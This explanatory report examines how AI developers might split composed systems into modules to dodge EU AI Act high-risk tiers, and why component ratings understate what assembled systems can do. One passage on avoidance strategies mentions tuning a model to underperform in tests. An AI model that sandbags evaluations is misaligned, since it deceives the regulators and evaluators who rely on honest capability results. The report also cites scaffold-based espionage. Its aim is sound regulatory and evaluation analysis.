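# Rating AI systems built from several components: how to stop evasion of risk tiers by splitting

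## Risk tiers, components and the incentive to split a system

Laws and certification schemes for artificial intelligence (AI) often sort systems into risk tiers, which determine the duties that apply to each system. A spam filter may carry no duties, while a program that ranks job applicants may need technical documentation, data controls and human oversight before anyone can sell it. To assign a tier, a rater has to know where the system begins and ends. This is unclear for many products because they combine several AI models with databases, search tools and ordinary software. A developer may face lighter duties by presenting such a product as several lower-risk systems instead of one.

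Intended purpose, training compute and measured capability are the usual triggers for a risk tier, and the European Union (EU) AI Act uses all three. Intended purpose is the use a provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The Act lists software for hiring decisions as high-risk because of its purpose, whatever technology it uses. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model (one that can serve many different tasks) poses "systemic risk" if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Measured capability is performance in tests. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) explains that a general-purpose model can also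 fall into the systemic-risk class if benchmarks or other technical tools reveal "high impact capabilities".

Each trigger can be evaded in a different way. A purpose trigger depends largely on how the provider describes the system's purpose. A compute threshold applies to a single model, so work spread over several models may stay under it. A capability test covers only the components the evaluator has connected before the test starts.

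### The EU AI Act in outline

The Act regulates AI systems by risk and general-purpose models by capability. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, presents the four risk levels for systems as a pyramid. Prohibited practices are at the top, followed by high-risk systems, systems with transparency duties, and systems with minimal or no risk, which the Act leaves unregulated. General-purpose models have a separate chapter, with the systemic-risk class as its upper tier. Most of the difficulty with split systems arises at the line between high risk and the levels below it.

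*Article 6*, the European Commission's online text of the classification rule, sets out two routes by which a system can become high-risk. Under the first, the system must be a safety component of a product covered by listed EU product-safety law, or be such a product itself, and that law must require an outside body to assess the product before sale. Medical devices and machinery are typical cases. The second route is a list of sensitive uses in Annex III of the Act, which includes employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Article 6(3), the "filter", exempts listed systems that do only a narrow or preparatory task, unless they profile people.

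The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, narrowed the product route. A system that serves solely for convenience, performance optimisation, quality control or similar purposes unrelated to safety no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The word "solely" gives a manufacturer some reason to separate a device's convenience functions from its safety functions. The proviso about failure limits what the manufacturer can gain, because a part whose failure would endanger health and safety is not excluded, however it is labelled.

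The amendment also delayed the high-risk duties. Those for the listed uses begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, as the National Law Review reported, and those for AI inside regulated products begin on 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was that technical standards were missing. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published one of them, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. So the high-risk duties don't bind anyone yet, and there is no enforcement record showing how providers split systems to avoid them.

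### Models, components, scaffolds and composed systems

A component is a model, tool, dataset or program that someone can supply or rate separately. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model consists of trained parameters (the numbers a network learns) and an architecture (the arrangement of those numbers), while a system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions and lets it attempt a task repeatedly. A composed system is a set of components connected to work together on a task.

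An invented recruitment tool shows how the pieces fit:

> CVs and job advert → interface → scaffold ⇄ (CV reader, skills database, scoring model, list builder) → ranked shortlist → recruiter

The CV reader and the scoring model are AI models, the skills database is a dataset, and the list builder is an ordinary program. All four are components, and so is the scaffold. The scaffold passes material between the other four and controls retries, and they can't produce a shortlist without it. The composed system is everything from the interface to the shortlist.

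Risk depends on effective capability, meaning what the composed system can do with the tools, access and running time it will actually have. A scoring model with no access to CVs has little effect on anyone's job prospects, but once it is part of a hiring tool, it may determine which candidates a recruiter ever sees.

Existing definitions give a rater uneven help with these boundaries. Sun and colleagues reviewed the academic literature and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms, many of them derived from the definition of a system. The gap has already mattered in disputes. When privacy regulators objected to Clearview AI, a US company that built a facial recognition system from up to three billion images, the company answered that its recognition algorithm and its database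 of encoded faces were separate technical components, and that the algorithm was neutral. Clearview kept operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. The case shows a company defending a system by describing its parts separately, but it doesn't prove that this defense works, because Sun and colleagues point out that differences in privacy law explain most of the outcome.

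### What a developer saves

Splitting means presenting one composed system as several separate ones so that each gets a lower tier. The maker of the recruitment tool might sell the CV reader as a document converter, the database as a skills dictionary, the scoring model as a text-comparison service and the list builder as a spreadsheet add-on. Re-bundling means joining separately approved components into a system that nobody rated. The person who does this may be a customer, and the original maker may not know about it.

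Risk thresholds create an incentive to split a system because duties increase sharply at the threshold while risk does not. Two systems on either side of it may be almost equally dangerous, yet only the one above it carries the upper-tier duties. A provider can therefore avoid the fixed cost of those duties by making a small change to how it presents a system.

When it proposed the Act, the Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system that cost €170,000 to develop. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) gives this as up to 4–5% of investment in high-risk AI, with possible verification costs of another 2–5%. Businesses whose systems fall outside the high-risk class "would not have to incur any costs". A provider that relies on the Article 6(3) filter must still register its system, which takes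 about 2.5 hours at €40 an hour according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025). In that document, the Commission proposed dropping the registration, but the adopted amendment kept the paragraph of Article 6 that requires it.

With these figures, and leaving verification aside, one system compares with four modules as follows.

| How the provider presents the product | Calculation | Compliance cost |
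|---|---|---|
| One high-risk system | 1 × €6,000–7,000 | €6,000–7,000 |
| Four modules, none in a listed use | 4 × €0 | €0 |
| Four modules in listed uses, all exempt | 4 × €100 | €400 |
| Four modules, one still high-risk | 1 × €6,000–7,000, others €0 | €6,000–7,000 |
| Four modules, all high-risk | 4 × €6,000–7,000 | €24,000–28,000 |

Splitting a system saves money only if every module falls below the high-risk threshold. The Commission treated most of the compliance cost as fixed for each application, so one high-risk module would cost about as much as the unsplit system, and four would cost about four times as much. In the recruitment example, the scoring model would probably profile applicants. If so, the filter could not exempt it, and its maker would have to argue that the model is not a recruitment system at all.

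The Commission's estimate of €6,000–7,000 is on the low side. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the research behind the Commission's numbers, put total compliance cost at roughly 17% of investment, or about €29,000 on a €170,000 system. The Commission reached its lower figure by leaving out work on accuracy and robustness (€10,733), which a competent firm does anyway, and human oversight (€7,764), which falls mainly on the user. It then assumed that firms already do about a third of the rest. It later estimated that costs would be about 34% higher without harmonised standards, which would raise its estimate to roughly €8,000–9,400.

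A much larger cost depends on whether the firm already has a quality management system, meaning documented internal procedures for design, testing and correction. The supporting study estimated that setting one up would cost a firm up to €330,000. According to *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), a news article in WIRED magazine, Commission staff left this out of their estimate because most companies making AI systems already had such a system, and counting it would be "misleading". Ben Mueller included it in his competing study for the Center for Data Innovation, which produced a higher figure. Either approach can be right, depending on the firm. A medical-device maker with certified procedures saves a few thousand euros by escaping the high-risk class. A start-up with a single product and no such procedures might save more than €300,000, although the Act lets smaller providers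 scale their quality system to their size.

The difference changes the effect of penalties. Suppose a regulator catches one in a hundred providers that misclassify a system, and fines it €1 million. The expected fine is €10,000, which is more than a saving of €7,000 but less than one of €300,000. A firm that can present its system in a way that breaks no rule doesn't have to weigh a fine against the saving.

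### Ordinary modular engineering

Developers usually build systems from components for reasons unrelated to risk tiers. A team that builds a good CV reader can reuse it in payroll software. A small part with a defined input and output is easier to test than a large program, and when something fails, the engineers know where to look. Separation also helps security, because a malicious file can do less damage if the component that opens strangers' documents has no access to the personnel database.

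The AI Act provides for high-risk systems that contain parts from several suppliers. Article 25(4), as amended, requires the provider of a high-risk system and a third party that supplies a model, tool or component for it to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. This requirement does not apply to free and open-source components other than general-purpose models.

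A rater can therefore learn little from the number of modules. It is more useful to ask whether the boundaries would fall in the same places if the tier line did not exist. A CV reader with its own customers, tests and release schedule has an engineering reason to be separate. Four "products" that nobody buys singly, and that share one contract and one set of test results, probably have no such reason. Motive is hard to prove, though, and a boundary can serve both engineering and evasion. The composed system poses the same risk whatever its maker intended, so a rater can often set the tier without considering motive and return to it when considering penalties.

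### Where splitting fits among avoidance strategies

Yew and colleagues use "avoision", a term from earlier legal scholarship, for conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. They include a strategy only if it complies with the letter of the Act, goes against its intent and makes economic sense for the firm. Their taxonomy sorts strategies by how much of the Act still applies to a firm that uses them.

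A firm might try to escape the Act's scope entirely by placing a person between the model's output and the final decision, then arguing that the output is only advice and not the work of an autonomous system. It might instead seek an exemption, for instance by presenting commercial work as scientific research or by releasing a model as "open source" while withholding what others would need to use it. Or it might accept that the Act applies but seek a lighter category. To do this, it could choose benchmarks on which a model looks weak, tune the model to underperform in tests, or describe its intended purpose so narrowly that duties pass to whoever uses it more widely. Yew and colleagues find a precedent in the American car market. Chrysler imported a 2001 vehicle as a passenger car to avoid an import tax on light trucks, then removed the rear seats so that it counted as a light truck under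 more lenient environmental rules.

This taxonomy has no separate heading for splitting. It belongs mainly with the category strategies, since the aim is to get each module a lower risk class than the whole system would get. But it can also draw on the other two groups, since one module may qualify for an exemption while another passes as ordinary software outside the Act. The closest case in the paper is a video-tagging service. Several AI models outside the EU label a video's speech, images and sound. A rule-based program, also outside the EU, merges the labels into one tag, and only that tag reaches European users. The firm can then argue that no AI output enters the EU, though users get the same result as before.

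These are mostly predictions. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that little documentation of avoision under the Act exists so far, that they often rely on precedents from other fields, and that courts may find some of the strategies implausible. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, writes more directly about splitting, saying that high-risk systems "may be fragmented, modularised, or rebranded" to avoid thresholds, but supports this with argument and no data. Whether splitting counts as avoision depends on how the law draws the boundary of a system. The Commission's draft guidance of May 2026 contains a rule on split architectures. Where the modules count as one system under such a rule, a provider that rates them separately has simply misclassified that system.

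## Why ratings of the parts do not give the rating of the whole

Once a rater has decided that the parts of the recruitment tool form one composed system, reusing the existing test reports on the parts would save work, but giving the system the highest tier that any part received can make its rating too low or too high. The rating can be too low because connected components can do things that none of them can do alone, and too high because components sometimes interfere with each other.

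*Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic, 2026) describes eight common ways of connecting models, algorithms and tools. Five directly affect capability. A sampler generates many candidate answers and selects or combines them. A verifier checks an answer and triggers another attempt if it falls short. An aggregator runs several models in parallel and merges their outputs. A retriever fetches outside information, and a tool executor sends subtasks to a calculator, a code interpreter or another program. A provider can sell most of these components separately, and testing each one alone would miss any capability gained by connecting them.

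### Repeated attempts and chains of steps

A model that solves a certain kind of task 5% of the time looks weak in a test. Now connect it to a checker, meaning a program that can recognise a correct answer but can't produce one, and let the model try 60 times. If the attempts are independent and the checker never errs, the system fails only when all 60 attempts fail. With p for the success rate of one attempt and n for the number of attempts:

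> success = 1 − (1 − p)^n = 1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%

A rater who tested the parts separately would have recorded 5% for the model and nothing for the checker.

Some tasks have a nearly perfect test of success. For example, an attacker trying to break into a computer learns at once whether an attempt worked. No comparable test exists for predicting whether a job applicant will do well, so repeated attempts would improve the recruitment tool much less.

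Independence is the weaker assumption, because a model tends to fail repeatedly for the same reason. Suppose it solves half of the tasks 10% of the time and can never solve the other half. Its average success rate is still 5%, but 60 attempts now solve only about 50% of the tasks. If it always solves the same 5% and never any others, repetition adds nothing. Differences in difficulty between tasks can only lower the 95% figure. The chance of failing all n attempts, (1 − p)^n, is a convex function of p, so its average over easy and hard tasks is at least as high as it would be if every task had the average difficulty.

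Checkers also make mistakes. Let the system return the first answer that the checker accepts, and let the checker accept every correct answer along with a fraction b of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are correct is then

> p / (p + (1 − p) × b)

With p and b both at 5%, this comes to 51%. More attempts can't raise it, because they produce wrong answers that the checker accepts about as fast as they produce right ones. Rejecting correct answers does less damage. With a checker that rejects a fifth of the correct answers but never accepts a wrong one, the system still reaches 91% after 60 attempts.

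A system that must complete several steps in a row can be less reliable than any of its components. If a task needs ten steps and the system gets each one right 95% of the time, with independent errors, it completes the task in 0.95^10 of cases, or about 60%. Yet every component would look reliable in a separate test. The completion rate is higher if errors are correlated, because failures that cluster in the same runs leave more of the other runs intact. A checker also raises the rate if it catches a bad step in time for a second try.

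| Arrangement | Assumptions | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 60 attempts at 5% each | Independent attempts, perfect checker | 95% |
| 60 attempts at 5% on average | Half the tasks out of reach, 10% on the rest, perfect checker | 50% |
| 60 attempts at 5% each | Checker accepts 1% of wrong answers | 82% |
| 60 attempts at 5% each | Checker accepts 5% of wrong answers | 51% |
| 10 steps at 95% each | Independent steps, no checker | 60% |
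| 10 steps at 95% on average | Half the runs flawless, 90% per step in the rest, no checker | 67% |
| 10 steps at 95% each | Checker catches half the errors, one retry per step | 77% |
| 10 steps at 95% each | Perfect checker, one retry per step | 98% |

Combining components with the same individual scores can produce anything from a small gain to a very large one. The size of the gain depends on whether errors repeat, how often the checker accepts a wrong answer, and how many retries the scaffold allows, none of which appear in any component's test report.

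### Division of labour

Components can also make up for each other's weaknesses. Suppose one model succeeds at the first stage of a two-stage task 90% of the time and at the second 10% of the time, while another model does the reverse. Alone, each model completes the task 9% of the time (0.9 × 0.1). A scaffold that gives each model the stage it is good at completes the task 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), provided the handover loses nothing. The recruitment tool works this way. Its CV reader can't compare candidates and its scoring model can't read a scanned page, so each would fail if an evaluator tested it on the whole job.

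Gravara and colleagues give an example in which problems are divided between models by difficulty. They ran eight models on 100 school-level mathematics problems, and a small model, Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters, solved 78% of them. The remaining problems needed models that cost up to about 100 times as much per query. A "cascade" sends every problem to the cheap model first and passes it to the expensive one only if a scoring function rejects the answer.

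### When merging outputs adds something

Many systems send differently worded prompts to several copies of one model and merge the answers. Because the copies are identical, one better prompt might give the designer everything that merging does. In *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026) worked out mathematically when merging gives the designer something more.

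They use a principal-agent model, a tool from economics in which one party sets rewards and another acts on them. The principal is the system designer and the agents are the copies. An output is a list of non-negative numbers x = (x₁, …, x_M), each measuring how strongly the output shows one characteristic, such as a topic or a type of error. Two limits apply:

- The copies have limited capabilities. A set of linear inequalities, written Cx ≤ 0, rules out some combinations of characteristics. A model might, for instance, be unable to give useful detail without some errors.
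- The designer has limited control through prompts. A prompt can reward only a few broad features, each of which rises with a weighted sum of the characteristics.

Each copy produces the permitted output that earns the highest reward within a budget. The budget represents running time and caps the sum of the numbers in x. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan call an output "elicitable" if some reward and budget would lead a single copy to produce it. Merging gives the designer new power when each input is elicitable but the merged result is not.

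Their small examples have three characteristics and two features, F₁ = x₁ + q·x₃ and F₂ = x₂ + q·x₃. The number q sets how much the third characteristic counts towards both features.

**Support expansion.** The support of an output is the set of characteristics it shows at all. Let q be 0.6, with no capability limits, and suppose the designer wants an even mix of the first two characteristics, (½, ½, 0). That mix scores 0.5 on both features. For the same budget, a copy could produce (0, 0, 1), which scores 0.6 on both, so any reward based on the features leads the copy away from the mix. The designer can instead reward F₁ in one copy and F₂ in another. The copies return (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and averaging these outputs gives the mix.

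**Feasibility expansion** occurs when combined copies produce an output that no single copy can produce under any prompt. Now let x₃ be desirable and x₁ and x₂ undesirable, with the limit x₃ ≤ x₁ + x₂, so that a copy can't deliver the desirable characteristic without at least as much of the undesirable ones in total. With q = 2, two copies can return (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Taking the smaller number in each position gives (0, 0, 1), which has only the desirable characteristic and so exceeds the limit on a single copy.

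**Binding set contraction.** If the limit is reversed to x₁ + x₂ ≤ x₃, a copy can now produce (0, 0, 1). But with q at 0.2 the features hardly register x₃, and the copy earns more by adding as much of the bad characteristics as the limit allows. The prompts therefore yield outputs exactly at the limit, which makes the limit "binding". Two of these outputs are again (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Taking the smaller number in each position gives (0, 0, 1), which is strictly within the limit.

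Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan prove that, however crude or skilful the prompts are, merging helps only if the merged output meets at least one of two conditions. The first is that a single copy could not produce it. The second is that, compared with each input, it either has a characteristic that input lacks or is clear of a limit that input had reached.

The proof is based on small changes to an output. If some permitted change would save budget without lowering any feature, a copy will always move away from that output, whatever the reward. Merging adds power only if the merged output has such a change available and none of the inputs does.

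The converse is only partly true. Feasibility expansion always adds power for some set of features. Support expansion and binding set contraction guarantee added power only in a stronger form, in which the same change is unavailable to all the inputs by a minimum margin. One consequence for very capable models is that, if the copies face no capability limits, keeping only what their outputs have in common never adds power, but adding their outputs together still can.

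To test whether real language models behave this way, Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for lists of research papers. They used the same model to judge what share of the titles in each list belonged to each topic, and averaged the results over 30 trials. In the test of support expansion, they wanted a list covering both complexity theory and macroeconomics, but the prompts could name only the broader fields of computer science theory and economics. Joining two lists gave 43% complexity theory and 47% macroeconomics. The best single prompt, found by searching all the allowed prompts, gave 74% and 0%.

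The other two mechanisms had much smaller effects. For feasibility expansion, the researchers kept only the papers that appeared in both of two lists on blockchain and neighbouring subjects. Of these papers, 22% were on distributed systems, compared with 39% for the nearest single prompt, while the blockchain share was 67% in both cases. For binding set contraction, the overlap of two lists was 87% deep learning and included nothing from the unwanted topics. The nearest single prompt gave 83% deep learning and 11% from one of the unwanted topics. Other models, including GPT-5.4, gave similar results in almost all variations.

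When Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan let a single prompt name both complexity theory and macroeconomics, 52% of the titles it produced counted towards the first and 51% towards the second (a title can count towards both). The largest gain in the experiment therefore came from the restriction on prompts, and a user with better prompts could have got it from one copy of the model. An evaluator who finds that a merged system beats a single model should try better prompts on the single model before attributing the gain to the connection.

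The theorem lets a rater dismiss some combinations. If a module only filters or reorders what one model already returns, and the result shows no new characteristic and escapes no limit, the module adds no capability of this kind. But the theorem covers only a single round of merging, so it leaves out tools and scaffolds that feed results back for another attempt. A new output is also not necessarily more dangerous. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan mention that other researchers have combined models adversarially to produce unsafe results, so models that each passed a safety review can still be misused in combination.

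### Running time, tools and restricted data

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, collect cases from outside the laboratory. They use "non-model gains" for improvements that do not come from a better base model, the trained model underlying a system. They worry that companies and regulators concentrate on testing models before release, when many of the systems that will use them do not yet exist. They divide the gains into three types.

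Inference gain comes from giving a model more computation while it works on a task, through longer reasoning or more parallel attempts. Extra computation did little for early language models, but reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful results, made later ones much better at using it. Goemans and colleagues cite a method that brought Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, level with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini by repeatedly merging the model's own attempts. They also cite DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens (the word fragments models read and write).

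Systems gain comes from tools, prompting strategies and scaffolds. Google's Big Sleep joined a language model to a code browser and a debugger, ordinary programmers' tools that no risk scheme would place in a high tier. It became the first agent of its kind to discover a "zero-day", a software flaw unknown to the software's maker. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code and used it for espionage. Building a scaffold costs much less than training a model, and anyone can copy the design once it is known.

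The third type, asset gain, comes from something that neither the developer nor the testers had, such as classified data, government expertise or specialised hardware. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised datasets improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training computation would have. They say they can't estimate the effect of restricted assets, because outsiders can't examine those assets. In a civilian case, an employer could connect the scoring model to its private records of how past employees turned out, and the combination could then make predictions that the vendor never tested.

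The gains often occur together. An agent that searches for software flaws needs tools to find them and running time to test many possibilities. But Goemans and colleagues present selected successes in a position paper and don't measure how common such gains are. They say that most systems built on frontier models do not meaningfully advance capability, and that standard tools and prompts do not change the safety assessment of the base model. Nine of the eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which would share responsibility with system builders under some of their proposals. The proposals should be read with care for that reason, but the affiliation doesn't affect the cases.

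### One model with two scores

A clean measurement of what a scaffold contributes would keep the model fixed and change only the software around it. Recent results on ARC-AGI-3 come close. In this benchmark, the player must discover the rules and goals of unfamiliar turn-based games by acting, without instructions. In November 2026 ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, listed a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which the model reached on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to the ARC Prize announcement quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

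The two setups differ mainly in memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 about the preceding model, explains that the standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects. The adapted setup preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses the earlier part of long sessions ("compaction") so that the model can keep using it. GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapted one. The better result cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the other.

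ARC Prize repeated the comparison at six levels of reasoning effort, from none to the maximum. On the standard setup, scores ranged from 17.5% at the "low" setting to 62.7%, and the model scored 35.2% with no reasoning, higher than at "low". On the adapted setup, no score fell below 96.7%. For this model, preserving memory raised the score more than adding any amount of reasoning did.

The same model can score differently depending on the software that runs it. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) reports that the benchmark's official software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out each game afresh. The software also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score on the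 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. That rule is sound for ranking models, but the relevant score for a risk rating is the one from the setup that customers will use. OpenAI says it runs both settings in ChatGPT and in its coding product Codex, so a rater of those products should start from the adapted score. A rater of another product built on the same model would first have to find out how that product's scaffold handles memory.

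Tools also affect the results. In a third setup, GPT-6 Astra could write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote programs to find routes, handle combat, predict patrols, and compare its predictions with what it observed. ARC Prize treats the results of that setup as the combined performance of the model and its tools. Small models can use the same approach. In mid-2026 ARC Prize (2026) gave first prize in an ARC-AGI-3 contest to Tufa Labs, whose entry was a small open model that played each game by writing and running Python. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the team later won the year's full ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. Neither source gives the same model's score without Python, so it is unknown how much the tool contributed.

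### When a composed system does worse

Adding components can also reduce performance. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim and colleagues, December 2025) compared one agent (a model that acts in steps and uses tools) with four arrangements of several agents. It tested 180 configurations, using three model families and four benchmarks, and held tools and token budgets constant. On financial analysis, which agents can divide among themselves, a team with a central coordinator performed 80.9% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every multi-agent arrangement did worse than the single agent, by 39% to 70%.

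Kim and colleagues attribute much of the loss to coordination. Agents that exchange messages use tokens a single agent could have used on the task, and the loss is greatest in tasks that need many tools. Agents that worked independently, with nobody checking their results, amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 under a central coordinator. When a single agent already solved more than about 45% of the tasks, using a team brought no improvement or made results worse. These results fit the arithmetic of chains, since each handover adds a step that can fail and a coordinator catches only some of the errors.

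Gravara and colleagues also found small losses in accuracy when they built composed systems for detecting objects in images, answering questions and solving mathematical problems. The systems came within 2.5 to 4 percentage points of single large models. They were built to reduce delay and cost, and they cut delay by up to 60% and cost by up to 71%. The results don't show that composition harms performance in general, and the study didn't compare teams of agents with a single agent. A rater could read the results as a warning, since several modest components were nearly as accurate as a much more expensive model.

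These findings show that adding components does not always add capability, so a rule that automatically raised the tier for each added component would overrate many systems. But the average over 180 configurations describes arrangements that researchers chose in order to compare them. A developer tries several arrangements and ships one that works, so the systems that reach a rater are more likely to be among those that gained capability. The fixed token budget also makes the comparison fair, but a customer who is willing to pay for more running time isn't bound by it. Whether combining components raises or lowers capability depends on the task and how the components are connected, and only a test of the assembled system will settle it for a particular product.

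### The base model as the main limit

Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that scaffolds and running time can't achieve much unless the model is already strong. They accept that Big Sleep and many other well-known successes used models at or near the frontier, but they reply that weaker, widely available models keep improving too. As these models improve, more people can reach a dangerous level of capability by adding tools and running time, even if the most capable systems still depend on the newest models.

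The ARC-AGI-3 scores give the objection some support. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games with both memory settings on. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% without them, on a reserved set that seems to be harder, since Sol's score on the standard setup was 13.3% on the public games and only 7.8% on the official leaderboard. Switching to the better model therefore raised the score more than improving the old model's scaffold did, although the different sets of games make this a rough comparison. The newer model also gained more from the adapted setup than the older one did, about 37 points against 25. Goemans and colleagues expect this pattern for complex scaffolds, which they think can yield increasing returns as the base model improves.

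The formula for repeated attempts shows why the model's own ability is hard to separate from the gain from composition. With a perfect checker, sixty independent attempts raise a success rate of 0.1% to about 6%, a rate of 1% to 45%, and a rate of 5% to 95%. The checker adds nothing if the model can't solve the task at all, but when the model rarely succeeds, a small improvement in the model greatly improves the system. If an update raised the model's score on a component test from 1% to 5%, probably no one would reconsider its tier, even though the system's success rate would have risen from 45% to 95% with no change to any other part.

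## Deciding which components count as one system

An evaluator who wants to test an assembled system must first know which components belong to it. The AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Both a single scoring model and a whole recruitment platform that contains one fit this definition, so a rater can't use the definition alone to decide which components count as one system.

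The appliedAI Institute's *The hidden first step of AI Act compliance* explains that a firm that draws a system's boundary too widely will apply high-risk duties to components that don't need them, while one that draws it too narrowly will overlook high-risk elements. The institute's example is a human-resources platform with a résumé screener, a module that analyses video interviews, an assistant that drafts interview notes and a dashboard that summarises candidates' feedback. Rated separately, the screener and the video module are high-risk, the assistant carries transparency duties and the dashboard is low-risk. But all four applications belong to one workflow, whose single purpose is recruitment. The institute advises firms to document and justify the boundary they choose, but it offers no rule for choosing one.

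The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, contain such a rule. The draft is not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation closed on 23 July, and the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance-software company. The Commission appears not to have adopted one by early December. The wording may change, so a rater who relies on the draft should note the paragraph and date.

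### The split-architecture rule

Under paragraph 75 of the draft, several AI systems that form part of a more complex one count as a single system if their combined intended purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. To prevent circumvention by design, "split architectures are assessed as a whole". A module that would be exempt by itself loses its exemption if the overall configuration influences key aspects of a decision in a listed high-risk use. The same rule applies to AI agents that coordinate through linked actions if those actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose.

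Evidence of either a combined purpose or joint outputs is enough to count components as one system. Evidence of a combined purpose is mostly found in documents. A vendor that advertises four modules as a complete hiring suite has given them one purpose, even if customers can buy them separately. Evidence of joint outputs is found in how data flows between components. If a ranker's score depends on what a parser extracted from the CV, the two components produce the result together, however the vendor markets them.

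The test depends mostly on the phrase "materially influence", which the Commission does not quantify. The Commission relies on recital 53 of the Act, under which a system has no material influence if it doesn't affect the substance, and thereby the outcome, of a decision. A rater can apply this by asking whether a different output from a component would change the outcome. Suppose a parser misreads an employment date and the applicant drops from 40th to 60th place. If the recruiter reads only the first 50 applications, the parser's error has changed the outcome. Offering the applicant Tuesday instead of Thursday, as a scheduling tool might, doesn't affect the outcome.

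Adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class. The European Commission reasons that human involvement can't change a provider's intended purpose for a system. Human involvement can only help show that the system's own task is procedural or preparatory, or that the system merely improves work a human has already completed.

Paragraph 76 limits the rule in two ways. A strictly procedural or preparatory function linked to a high-risk system can keep its exemption if it is "genuinely separable" from that system and does not structure or feed outputs that materially influence an individual case. A component is outside the high-risk rules altogether if it is genuinely separable, is put into service independently, and does not contribute to a high-risk purpose. A provider must document and register an exempt system, but not one that is out of scope.

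The draft does not define "genuinely separable". The term must mean more than the ability to run alone, since nearly any module with its own interface can do that, and paragraph 76 adds the condition about feeding outputs. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), a law firm summary, treats the whole paragraph as one narrow exception for components that are separable, do strictly procedural or preparatory work and do not contribute to the high-risk purpose. That is stricter than the text, but a provider whose component meets all three conditions is safe on either reading.

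Paragraph 75 is in the part of the draft about the uses listed in Annex III. A rater assessing safety components in a medical device can use its reasoning but can't cite it as the rule for products.

### The Article 6(3) filter

A module can lose an exemption only if it first qualifies for one under the filter in Article 6(3), which applies only to systems that already fall within a listed use. A system needs to meet just one of the filter's four conditions, and the provider makes the assessment itself. There is no separate inquiry into whether the system is dangerous, but the European Commission wants the conditions read narrowly because the filter is an exception to rules that protect fundamental rights.

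| Condition | Qualifies | Does not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| (b) Improving the result of completed human work | Flagging contradictions in a finished report | Replacing a human's plan with a substantially different one |
| (c) Detecting patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them | Comparing completed benefit checks for quality control | Proposing outcomes for live cases |
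| (d) Preparatory task | Finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim | Recommending how to decide the claim |

Conditions (a) and (d) matter most for split systems, since a developer who divides a product will usually describe the smaller modules as procedural or preparatory. A preparatory task must come before the assessment of a case, while a narrow procedural task may also take place during it. A preparatory output must also be general, such as background information for an official. An output that evaluates the particular case is too close to the decision to qualify.

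Condition (b) requires that a person has already completed the activity and produced a result, and that the AI system's improvement to that result does not alter anyone's rights or legal or economic position. Condition (c) allows the system a more substantive role, because its findings may lead someone to revise a completed decision. But the human assessment must be complete before the system runs, the system may only compare it with earlier decisions, and a person must properly review any discrepancy before anything is changed.

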